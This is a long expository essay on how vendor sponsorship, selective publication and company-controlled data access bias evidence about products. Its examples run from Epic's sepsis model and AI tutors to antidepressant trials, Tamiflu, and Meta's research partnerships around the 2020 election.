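Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they used, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its warnings were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) later combined this study with outside tests of Epic's other models.

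| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside tests | Number of outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figures were higher in every row, but some gaps are less serious than others. The figures for the deterioration model are almost identical. Two of the outside studies of the readmission model covered unusual groups of patients, and a third took place in Switzerland. Results at the three Duke University hospitals ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, close to Epic's own. For the end-of-life model, two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients. The third covered over 215,000 older adults and found 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

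The sepsis gap is harder to dismiss. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give one possible cause: the first version used antibiotics to help predict sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that reacts to the order can look accurate without giving them new information. Another possible cause is that Epic tested the model against a definition of sepsis that did not rely on clinical criteria.

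These are poor choices for a product that is meant to warn doctors early, but they don't show that Epic wanted a flattering number. Patel and colleagues point out that any model can fit too closely to the hospitals where its developers built it, and then do worse with different patients or in later years. A university's model could have the same problem.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these criticisms and let hospitals adjust the model to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so its figures were about right this time. The first version ran in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

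The new result also has limits. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour of care and had no blood count by then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. All four health systems had also adjusted the model before using it, so the study does not show how it performs without adjustment. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The study did not test whether the model saved lives, which an effectiveness study would need to show.

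Outsiders could discover the first model's problems without Epic releasing anything, because the hospitals held both the model's scores and the patients' records. But progress was slow. The Michigan test came three years after the model's release, and in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

A single outside test isn't conclusive either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs from outside tests of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that wants to know how well the model works for its own patients has to test it on them.

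### Too few studies of AI tutors

Nobody can yet reliably compare the effects found by vendor-tied and independent studies of generative AI in education. Walker and colleagues sort their 52 causal studies by who used the tool, what the study measured and where it took place, but not by who paid. One of the studies, an eight-week trial by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, found learning gains when teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons. Several studies by university researchers also found gains, while others found no benefit. The studies differ too much in their tools, students and tests for readers to learn much about sponsors' influence by simply counting results.

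Even if the studies were more alike, 52 would probably be too few to detect a difference. Suppose 10 had ties to a vendor, 42 did not, and results varied between studies with an SD of 0.2. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 0.14 SD. If the independent studies averaged 0.10 SD, a gap proportionally as large as the one Wolf and colleagues found would be only 0.07 SD, so researchers would probably miss it.

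Comparing studies of the same product would help, as it did for drugs, but an AI tutor may change between the vendor's study and the independent one, whereas Prozac is the same molecule in every trial. If the independent study finds a smaller effect, the vendor can reply that the researchers tested an old version. The vendor will sometimes be right, since a test of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, is weak evidence about its second. Researchers can check this only if the vendor keeps the old version running or if they run both versions on the same people, as the four health systems did with Epic's models.

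## Results that are never released

Reviewers who compare vendors' studies with independent ones can count only released studies. *Selective release* means publishing some results or records and withholding others because of what they show. A vendor that runs several studies and publishes only the most favourable one can mislead buyers even if that study has no flaws.

Suppose a company tests its AI reading tutor in a school district and finds that it doesn't help. The company could say nothing about the study. It could publish the study but drop an outcome, such as by reporting that students read faster and leaving out that their comprehension didn't improve. Or it could relabel the failed trial a *pilot*, meaning a small rehearsal for a real trial, and present its next attempt as the first proper test. Companies also run genuine pilots, which few people expect them to publish, so outsiders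 can catch the relabelling only if the company described the trial publicly before it knew the result.

A company can also choose not to study a question. If it never tests how well children read once the tutor is switched off, it has no bad result to withhold, and no leak or court order can reveal one.

### The best of ten trials

Suppose an AI tutor has no effect at all, and its vendor tests it in ten trials. In each one, chance assigns 200 students to use the tutor and 200 to go without. The standard error, which measures how far a trial's result typically strays from the truth by luck, is:

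standard error = √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10 SD

Most of the ten results will fall between −0.20 and +0.20 SD, and their average will be close to zero. But if the vendor publishes only the best one, buyers will on average see:

expected best result = 1.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.15 SD

The 1.54 is the average value of the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

An effect of 0.15 SD is medium on Kraft's scale and more than twice the average in the 141 large public trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis examined. The published trial could have random assignment, an independent test and an honest analysis, and a buyer who checked every number in it would find nothing wrong.

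| Trials of a useless product | Expected result of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 SD |
| 5 | 0.12 SD |
| 10 | 0.15 SD |
| 20 | 0.19 SD |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few extra trials. Larger trials reduce it. Four times as many students would halve the standard error and lower the best result of ten to about 0.08 SD. Selection also exaggerates the effects of products that work a little. If the tutor's true effect were 0.05 SD, the best of ten trials of the original size would show about 0.20 SD.

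Tests of statistical significance give only partial protection. A trial of a useless product has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the product's favour, but the chance that at least one of ten trials will do so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%.

The same calculation applies to dropped outcomes. A vendor that measures ten unrelated outcomes in one trial and reports only the best will also show an effect of about 0.15 SD on average. Real outcomes are usually related, because children who do well on one reading test tend to do well on others. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the best result falls to about 0.11 SD on average.

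A buyer cannot tell from a published trial whether it was the only one the vendor ran or the best of ten. A buyer who knew that the vendor had run ten could allow for the selection.

### Antidepressants in journals and in government files

Outsiders can rarely count the studies a company has kept back. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) counted them for antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, using files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug, and must say in advance how they will analyse it. They then submit the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians run their own analysis.

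Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, gathered the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. His team then searched medical journals for each trial and wrote to the manufacturers about any it could not find.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
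| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |

A doctor who read all the journal articles would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Eleven articles contradicted the FDA, and each highlighted a favourable result as if it had been the main outcome. Nine of them left out the planned main outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence.

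The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published evidence made the drugs look about a third more effective. Turner and colleagues' figures also allow a rough breakdown of this gap. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 by the FDA's numbers, so the missing trials account for about 0.06 of the gap, and the way the journal articles reported the remaining trials accounts for about 0.04.

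All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when the team combined the trials. Selective release exaggerated a real benefit here, whereas in the ten-trial example it made a benefit appear where there was none. Someone who sees only the published results can't tell which has happened.

The study doesn't show whether the disappointing trials went unpublished because companies didn't submit them or because journals rejected them. The number of unpublished trials may be slightly too high, because the team did not count articles that covered several trials at once. Some of the unpublished trials may have had serious flaws, but Turner and colleagues argue that a company should then explain this publicly, out of fairness to the patients who took part.

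Trials of HIV drugs show a similar pattern. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, describes at least 13 that were still unpublished more than three years after they ended or researchers presented them at a meeting. At least nine had negative results, some of them preliminary.

### The Tamiflu reports

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the US had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Roche's antiviral drug Tamiflu. Health agencies in several countries said that it reduced complications such as pneumonia. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most of these claims to a single 2003 paper that combined ten of Roche's trials. The FDA had seen the same trials and concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications.

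Cochrane had relied on the 2003 paper in its review of flu drugs. While updating that review in 2009, Cochrane's reviewers found that eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. Cohen (2012), in *Roche responds*, adds that the trials' lead authors could not supply the raw data, and that the largest trial of Tamiflu as a treatment had appeared only as an abstract.

The reviewers asked Roche for its *clinical study reports*, the documents that companies write for regulators. These can run to thousands of pages and include the trial's original plan, the planned analysis and detailed tables of results. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised "full study reports" for the ten trials within days. It then supplied about 3,200 pages, but the reviewers told Cohen that one full report could exceed 8,000.

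Between October 2009 and January 2012, Roche gave a series of reasons for not sharing the full reports:

- It had already given the reports to another independent group. The reviewers could not see why this prevented Roche from sharing them again.
- The reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. They replied that it would have required them to keep the data secret, along with the agreement itself.
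- Some of the reviewers lacked independence and had made incorrect statements about Tamiflu. According to Doshi and colleagues, Roche never answered their request for details.
- Assessing medicines was the job of regulators, who could see the full data. But the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, did not hold full reports for at least 15 of the trials, apparently because it had not asked for them.

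Roche also mentioned protecting patients' privacy, which was a better reason. Privacy could justify removing personal details from the reports, but hardly withholding the plan for a trial.

The European agency released tens of thousands of pages to the reviewers in 2011 in response to a freedom of information request. Some of their findings were less alarming than they first appeared. One journal article had reported no serious side effects related to the drug, while the study report listed three as possibly related. Roche told Cohen that these three involved two patients. It said one had become pregnant, which the company routinely records, and the other had probably reacted to an antibiotic. The longer reports let outsiders ask about such cases, but they still needed Roche's answer to understand them.

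Roche eventually released the full reports, and the Cochrane team published its new analysis, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014). In that analysis, Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours on average but made no detectable difference to how many went to hospital. It seemed to prevent pneumonia in one patient out of 100, but no trial had confirmed those diagnoses with laboratory tests or similar evidence. In the five trials where doctors recorded pneumonia on a more detailed form, the difference could have been due to chance. The drug also caused vomiting in about one extra adult in 22.

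The reviewers had gone from repeating the claim about complications to finding little good evidence for it. In *Cochrane Acute Respiratory Infections Group's analysis is flawed in assessment of Tamiflu* (2014), Roche stood by its data and pointed out that 100 regulators had approved the drug. A timeline from CEBM, an Oxford research centre whose director co-wrote the review, records that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending Tamiflu. Other critics objected that the trials had mostly involved healthy people with mild illness, and so could not show whether the drug prevented severe illness.

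One remaining dispute is over which patients to count. The Cochrane team counted everyone assigned to the drug or the placebo, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. Roche's trials planned to focus on patients whose tests confirmed that they had flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later Roche-funded analysis that found a benefit of about a day in patients with confirmed flu and none in the others. This is biologically plausible because a flu antiviral can't cure an illness that isn't flu. But if taking Tamiflu affects whether a patient tests positive, the comparison is no longer fair, for the same reason that Oreopoulos and Low would not rely on a comparison of only the students who stayed in the Khanmigo sessions. Roche denied that its results had this bias.

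With full access, the two sides still disagreed about Tamiflu, but they could argue about specific choices, such as what counts as pneumonia. They could not have done that from two published trials and a summary.

### Who may publish

Researchers outside a company may run a trial without the right to publish it. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues read the original plans for 44 drug company trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 (*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, "Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials", 2006). They had first tried to study British trials but could not get access to the plans, according to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009).

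In 22 of the 44 trials, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had weaker restrictions, such as a right to review the manuscript, and only four had none. The published articles did not mention these restrictions. The researchers also found similar terms in 44 plans from 2004. A blog post about the study, *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), gives 61% as the share in which the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript.

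These figures measure how often companies could have blocked publication, not how often they did. The researchers selected the 44 earlier trials only from those that had ended in a published article.

Gøtzsche and colleagues also found 16 trials in which the company could see results as they accumulated, and another 16 in which it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. A company with both powers can stop when the results favor its product. If it tests a useless product, checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it finds one, its chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%. An AI company has both powers when it runs an experiment inside its own product.

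*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) surveyed lead academic authors from 200 company-funded trials in leading medical journals, and 80 answered. Of these, 63 had signed an agreement with the company, and 46 of the agreements covered publication. The survey did not establish how many companies owned the data, and a clause on publication may give a company only the right to read a draft.

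Most of the academics were happy with the arrangement. Only three said the company had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements. Sixty-three said they had access to the full dataset. Eight added that the company could comment on the manuscript but not veto it. However, company employees were among the authors in six of those eight trials, so the company may have had an indirect veto.

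These answers are reassuring about published trials, but the survey could not have detected the worst cases, in which a company stopped a trial from being published. Without an article, Rasmussen and colleagues would have had no author to contact. Academics who had fallen out with a company may also have been less willing to answer, or less likely to have led a major trial.

### Internal research at Meta and AI companies

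Technology companies learn about their products' effects mainly through researchers on their own staff. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, these researchers generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. A drug company has to set up a trial to find out what its drug does, whereas a social media or AI company constantly collects data on its users as part of running the service. It is likely to come across evidence of harm, or of no benefit, without looking for it.

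In 2025, four current or former Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on the risks its apps and virtual reality headsets posed to children. They alleged that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children who used the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

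That could be true, since companies have to be careful with children's data. But one allegation is harder to check than the other. Investigators can sometimes recover a deleted file or question the person who wrote it, but if researchers followed advice not to collect the data, there is nothing to recover.

The accusations have since reached the courts. Kerr (2026) reports in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* that in August 2026, lawyers for 29 US states accused Meta of covering up internal research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes court documents, made public that October, in which Meta rebuffed employees who wanted to study social media's effects on teenagers' health. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, who wrote with Bak-Coleman about the industry's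 influence, says in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026) that the documents contain explicit plans for studies whose design would favour the answer Meta wanted.

These documents are stronger evidence than outsiders usually get, because they show what people at the company wrote at the time. But they are a poor guide to how common such decisions were, because lawyers pick the documents that help their case, and a company with thousands of researchers will have produced many that don't.

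Selective release can mislead even when the favourable results are sound. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people to grieve, live longer and vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be right but point out that together they give a one-sided picture.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also discuss a study by Facebook employees, which found that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. The bans came during a surge in hate speech in 2020 that later subsided on other platforms too, so some of the fall might have happened without the bans. Facebook had presumably tried other measures over the years, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published study of one that failed. If Facebook tested ten measures and released only the best result, the ten-trial calculation would apply.

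Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after refusing to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models, in a well-known dispute over a company's control of its researchers' work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her. Google said that she had resigned and that the paper did not meet its standards for publication. A company that can withhold approval for a paper about risks can usually also withhold it for a study of whether its product works.

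Companies have legitimate reasons to review what their staff publish, including trade secrets and users' privacy. They also disclose some bad news, as OpenAI did with its neuroscience result and Khan Academy did with its comments on Khanmigo. But outsiders don't know how many results companies withhold. They heard about the Google paper because Gebru objected publicly, and they can't count the refusals that employees accept quietly.

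### What the law can compel

Turner's team could identify missing antidepressant trials because the law had required companies to report them to the FDA. The Cochrane team could get around Roche's refusals, at least partly, because a European regulator held some of the same reports.

Even with these powers, the FDA could not force journals to correct what they had printed. For decades it also treated companies' test data as exempt from freedom of information law. Turner's team had to get the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had obtained them by formal request. A filing system therefore helps outsiders only if the regulator asks for complete records and lets others see them.

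Most AI products face no comparable requirement, though those that count as medical devices are a partial exception. A company can sell an AI tutor to schools without telling any regulator how many times it has tested the tutor or what it found. The federal evidence rules for schools don't fill the gap, since a program can qualify with a single good study. Medical journals expect researchers to register trials in advance, but journals that publish research on technology usually don't.

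Lawsuits can force companies to release records, as they have with Meta. After a 2004 lawsuit, the drug company GSK also agreed to post details of all its clinical trials online, and Doshi and colleagues say this was critical to uncovering the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. But lawsuits usually follow serious harm. If an AI tutor only wastes half an hour of a child's day, nobody is likely to sue, and the vendor's unpublished trials will probably stay unpublished.

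Buyers could assume the worst about any vendor that publishes nothing, which would give vendors with decent results a strong reason to release them. This works well enough against a vendor with no published studies, but not against one that has released only the best of its ten trials, because the buyer doesn't know the other nine exist.

If a vendor tests its tutor in ten school districts and never releases the results, staff in all ten still know that a trial took place, and any district that gave its own tests still has the scores. By contrast, an experiment that a company runs inside its own chatbot may leave no record outside the company, and participants may never learn that they were in it.

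## Research access on a platform's terms

Social media companies have given outside researchers access to their records for longer than AI companies have. In two of the largest arrangements, both with Facebook, academics chose most of their own questions and could publish what they found. But they still had to trust the company about facts that affected their results, and in both cases they did not know an important fact.

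### The missing half of Facebook's users

In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted a plan to give academics data on how people interacted with posts and links, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). The company needed goodwill at the time because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their permission. Academics could apply for the data on posts and links through Social Science One, which the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nate Persily had founded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues quote researchers who saw the partnership as an attempt to "gain positive news coverage and to reduce political pressure on the company".

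The researchers then waited almost two years. The dataset that arrived in February 2020 contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, according to Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. For each link, it gave counts of views, clicks and shares, broken down by features such as users' age, country and political leaning. Facebook included only links that people had shared publicly about 100 times or more. It also added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what a particular person had read.

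In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures covered only about half of its users in the country. It had left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect. (Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the missing users as people *with* identified political preferences, but The New York Times and researchers who used the data both report the reverse.)

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on its most popular posts. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that its figures did not match the dataset Facebook had given researchers. A Facebook spokeswoman blamed "a technical error", according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. By then academics had been writing papers with the data for up to two years.

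Researchers could hardly have spotted the problem from the data alone. Suppose 100,000 Americans saw a news story, and Facebook could not detect the politics of 50,000 of them. The dataset would report about 50,000 views, which is a believable number. The totals would still add up, because users whose politics Facebook could not detect were missing from every row. To notice the gap, a researcher needed a second count of the same views, which only Facebook could produce. Giglietto had one only because Facebook had published it for another purpose.

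One team had some outside data. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022), four researchers describe comparing Facebook's Social Science One data with browsing records from Nielsen, an audience measurement company. In Nielsen's sample, 2.5% of clicks from Facebook went to fake news, compared with 10% in the Social Science One data. Most of the difference came from the 100-share rule, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly. When the team applied a similar rule to Nielsen's records, the proportion rose to 7%.

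That left a gap of three percentage points, which might have had a harmless cause, such as people behaving differently on phones and computers. After Facebook corrected its data, its figure also fell to 7%, so the missing users had apparently caused the gap. The comparison with outside data had shown a sign of the error, but the team had no way to tell it from an ordinary difference between two datasets.

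The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is a good reason to believe it was an accident. The team's main finding held, since the dataset still overstated the share of fake news, though by a factor of about three instead of four. Relying on a company's data can therefore produce mistakes that hurt the company. A faulty export from an AI tutor might just as easily leave out the students who gained most.

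The 100-share rule caused a subtler problem. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examines the dataset for 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and finds nearly identical ups and downs in countries with very different politics. It attributes the pattern to changes in how Facebook ranked posts. If a ranking change halves public sharing, a link that would have had 150 public shares gets only 75 and drops out of the dataset, even if plenty of people still read it. Someone studying a single country could easily mistake this for a loss of public interest in the news.

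### The 2020 election project

Meta drew on the same circle of academics for its study of the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the outside team, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 others, and were free to pick anyone who had already worked with Meta through Social Science One.

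Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, told Hendrix that this was efficient but that one could argue Meta had vetted these people in advance. The project had to move quickly because it began in the spring of an election year. The team also included several longtime critics of the company.

The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, but each experimental design needed Meta's approval, and Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Every paper had an outside academic as its lead author. Under the original rules, Meta's executives would not see results until a few weeks before publication, which gave them little chance to interfere.

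*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the main experiments. Some volunteers saw posts newest first instead of in the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. Others stopped seeing reshared posts, or saw fewer posts from friends and pages that shared their politics. These changes lasted three months and clearly affected what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

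Those results have ordinary limits unrelated to Meta's honesty. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation for the reshares experiment agreed to take part. Three months is also a short time to undo attitudes that people may have formed over decades, and political feelings are hard to calm during a presidential election.

Wagner judged the project against several conditions for independence. It failed two because Meta paid for the study and kept the individual records. It partly met two others, which required researchers to learn from insiders how the platform works and to help decide which papers come first. Wagner fairly called the result "independence by permission", since the academics had real freedom, but they had it because Meta had agreed to it, for one election in one country. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports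 that people involved in the project also warned against using it as a model.

The academics controlled the papers but not what Meta said about them. Meta wanted to publish its own interpretation before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that in the eventual statement, the Meta executive Nick Clegg wrote that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner pointed out that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the four papers, also objected to Clegg's reading.

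### Sixty-three emergency measures

Around the start of November 2020, while the experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to its platforms to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. It called these "break-glass" measures. The original papers did not mention them.

The timing matters most for the experiment on the order of posts, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. Its comparison group used Facebook's standard algorithm, which differed from its usual form for over half of that period. The paper reported that the algorithm showed people a smaller share of content from untrustworthy sources than the time-ordered feed did. Readers could conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation, but some of that protection may have been temporary.

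In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect by counting views of news from more than a thousand outlets. They used an outside organisation's ratings to identify untrustworthy outlets, whose share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Although they were critics of the project, they too needed Meta's data, and they used Facebook's links dataset, which had once been missing half of the American users.

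A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. The original paper found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed than in the time-ordered feed:

untrustworthy share in the algorithm's feed = 0.591 × share in the time-ordered feed

Suppose the measures caused the whole 24% fall in the share in the algorithm's feed from 3 November and had no effect on the time-ordered feed. They would have applied for 51 of the experiment's 91 days and lowered the algorithm's average share by about 13%. Without them, the algorithm's share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.68 of the time-ordered feed's. The normal algorithm would still have looked better than the time-ordered feed, but its share would have been 32% lower instead of 41% lower.

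This calculation is rough because Bagchi and colleagues measured views of news links, while the original study counted all posts from untrustworthy sources. Election misinformation may also have risen and fallen for reasons unrelated to Meta. Outsiders cannot do the calculation properly because they do not know exactly when most of the measures began or what each one did.

The effect on the polarisation results is harder to predict. If the measures also calmed the comparison group's feeds in other ways, the experiment may have missed a benefit of switching away from the usual algorithm. It compared the time-ordered feed with a version of Facebook that had unusually strict safeguards, and researchers cannot determine from that comparison what effect the everyday version would have had.

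*Science* published an editorial saying that Meta's emergency efforts may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to putting filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution. The comparison is a little unfair, since it suggests that Meta acted because of the study, when the election gave it another obvious reason.

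The academics had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. In later work, the project's researchers discussed the measures openly and suggested that these had helped cause swings in how many false stories spread widely. Meta generally defends the project by saying that the academics were independent. The project's website cites the analysis plans that the team published in advance as assurance that it "didn't hide any of the results". But those plans bound only the researchers, and nothing obliged Meta to keep its platform the same or to disclose any changes in the papers.

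A related criticism is that the academics gave Meta control over how the studies classified people and posts. Two of them, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), strongly reject this in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, though they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics answer that the studies relied on Meta's own classifiers, which outsiders cannot replicate, and that none of the original papers mentioned the emergency measures.

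The academics decided how to use the classifiers, but Meta had built them. In the experiment on like-minded friends, for instance, Meta's software predicted each user's politics on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anyone above 0.5 as conservative. If it put many moderates on the wrong side, the experiment would have hidden some of the wrong posts, and any real effect would have looked smaller. This kind of error is a particular problem for findings of no effect.

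### What the newest papers depend on

The project is still producing papers. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed most posts from untrustworthy sources from some volunteers' feeds for three months. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but people's beliefs and attitudes did not measurably change. The researchers also found that most users saw little of this content in the first place.

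Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), calls the paper good science but worries about how companies will use it. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Rizoiu explains that a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice. A source that nobody had checked therefore counted as trustworthy. The partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, though software then applied their verdicts to many similar posts.

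Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of those they flagged. If something similar was true of election news, the experiment removed only a small part of the misleading material. The finding that exposure was rare would then reflect how much the fact-checkers caught.

The emergency measures seem less important here. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts that a typical participant saw on Facebook each day. If the measures had already cut such posts by 24% for the whole period, the experiment would have removed about four without them. One more post a day seems very unlikely to have changed the result.

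In another paper, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank about their dependence on Meta. They studied 49 networks of accounts that had deceived people about who was behind them, and found that the networks reached at least 37 million American Facebook users. Meta identified all 49 networks and decided which accounts belonged to each. The researchers warn that Meta may never have caught some networks and had not preserved the data on others. The true number could therefore be higher, but they cannot say by how much.

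That number could only have come from inside Meta, because outsiders can't see who viewed a post. Earlier studies had to guess who had seen one from signs such as who followed an account. Working with Meta let the academics learn things that no outsider could have learned otherwise, which is the best argument for such arrangements.

### How honest researchers can produce a biased literature

Both of Facebook's arrangements gave a small group of academics data that their colleagues could not get. Such selective access can bias a field through industrial selection, even if all the researchers do honest work. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains how, starting with a disaster in heart medicine.

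In the late 1970s, many cardiologists believed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard was cautious and wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which takes years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, tested whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker test. Morganroth chaired an industry conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should judge the drugs, and the quicker test gradually became standard.

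When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to study the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled their contracts with Winkle. They didn't have to argue or suppress anything. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

The companies had chosen to fund Morganroth, who already agreed with them. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after taking their money, and could truthfully say that it had changed nothing.

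Perhaps the money influenced the researchers without their noticing. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of 20 researchers whom money cannot influence. The researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without treatment and 45% of the time with the drug, so the right answer is not to use it. The model then repeats these steps:

1. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option currently looks better to them.
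2. Researchers use slightly different methods, so the same drug may succeed 43% of the time by one researcher's measure and 49% by another's.
3. Everyone updates their beliefs, correctly, from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, and is more likely to copy someone who runs many trials.
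5. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the drug look good enough, for example by giving it a success rate above 48%.

The company's funding influences the field even though the company never asks anyone to change a method or hide a result. The researchers it funds produce more of the evidence and train more of the newcomers.

Suppose 20 researchers study a drug, each running 75 trials, and 5 of them use methods that make it look more effective than it is. If a newcomer's chance of learning such a method equals the share of trials that use one, that chance is 25%. If the drug company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, they run 875 of the 2,000 trials, and the newcomer's chance rises to 44%. Some newcomers who learn these methods then qualify for the company's money, and the share of trials using them can keep growing.

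In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even modest funding made the researchers noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer. This happened only when the researchers used different methods. If they all used the same method, the funding did no harm because the company had nobody to favour.

Public funding can make the problem worse. A government agency that gives grants to the most productive researchers will tend to pick people who are productive because a company already pays them. In the example above, suppose an agency funds 50 more trials for anyone who runs at least 100. Only the company's five researchers qualify, and their share of all trials rises from 44% to 50%. In the simulations, public funding helped when the agency ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity.

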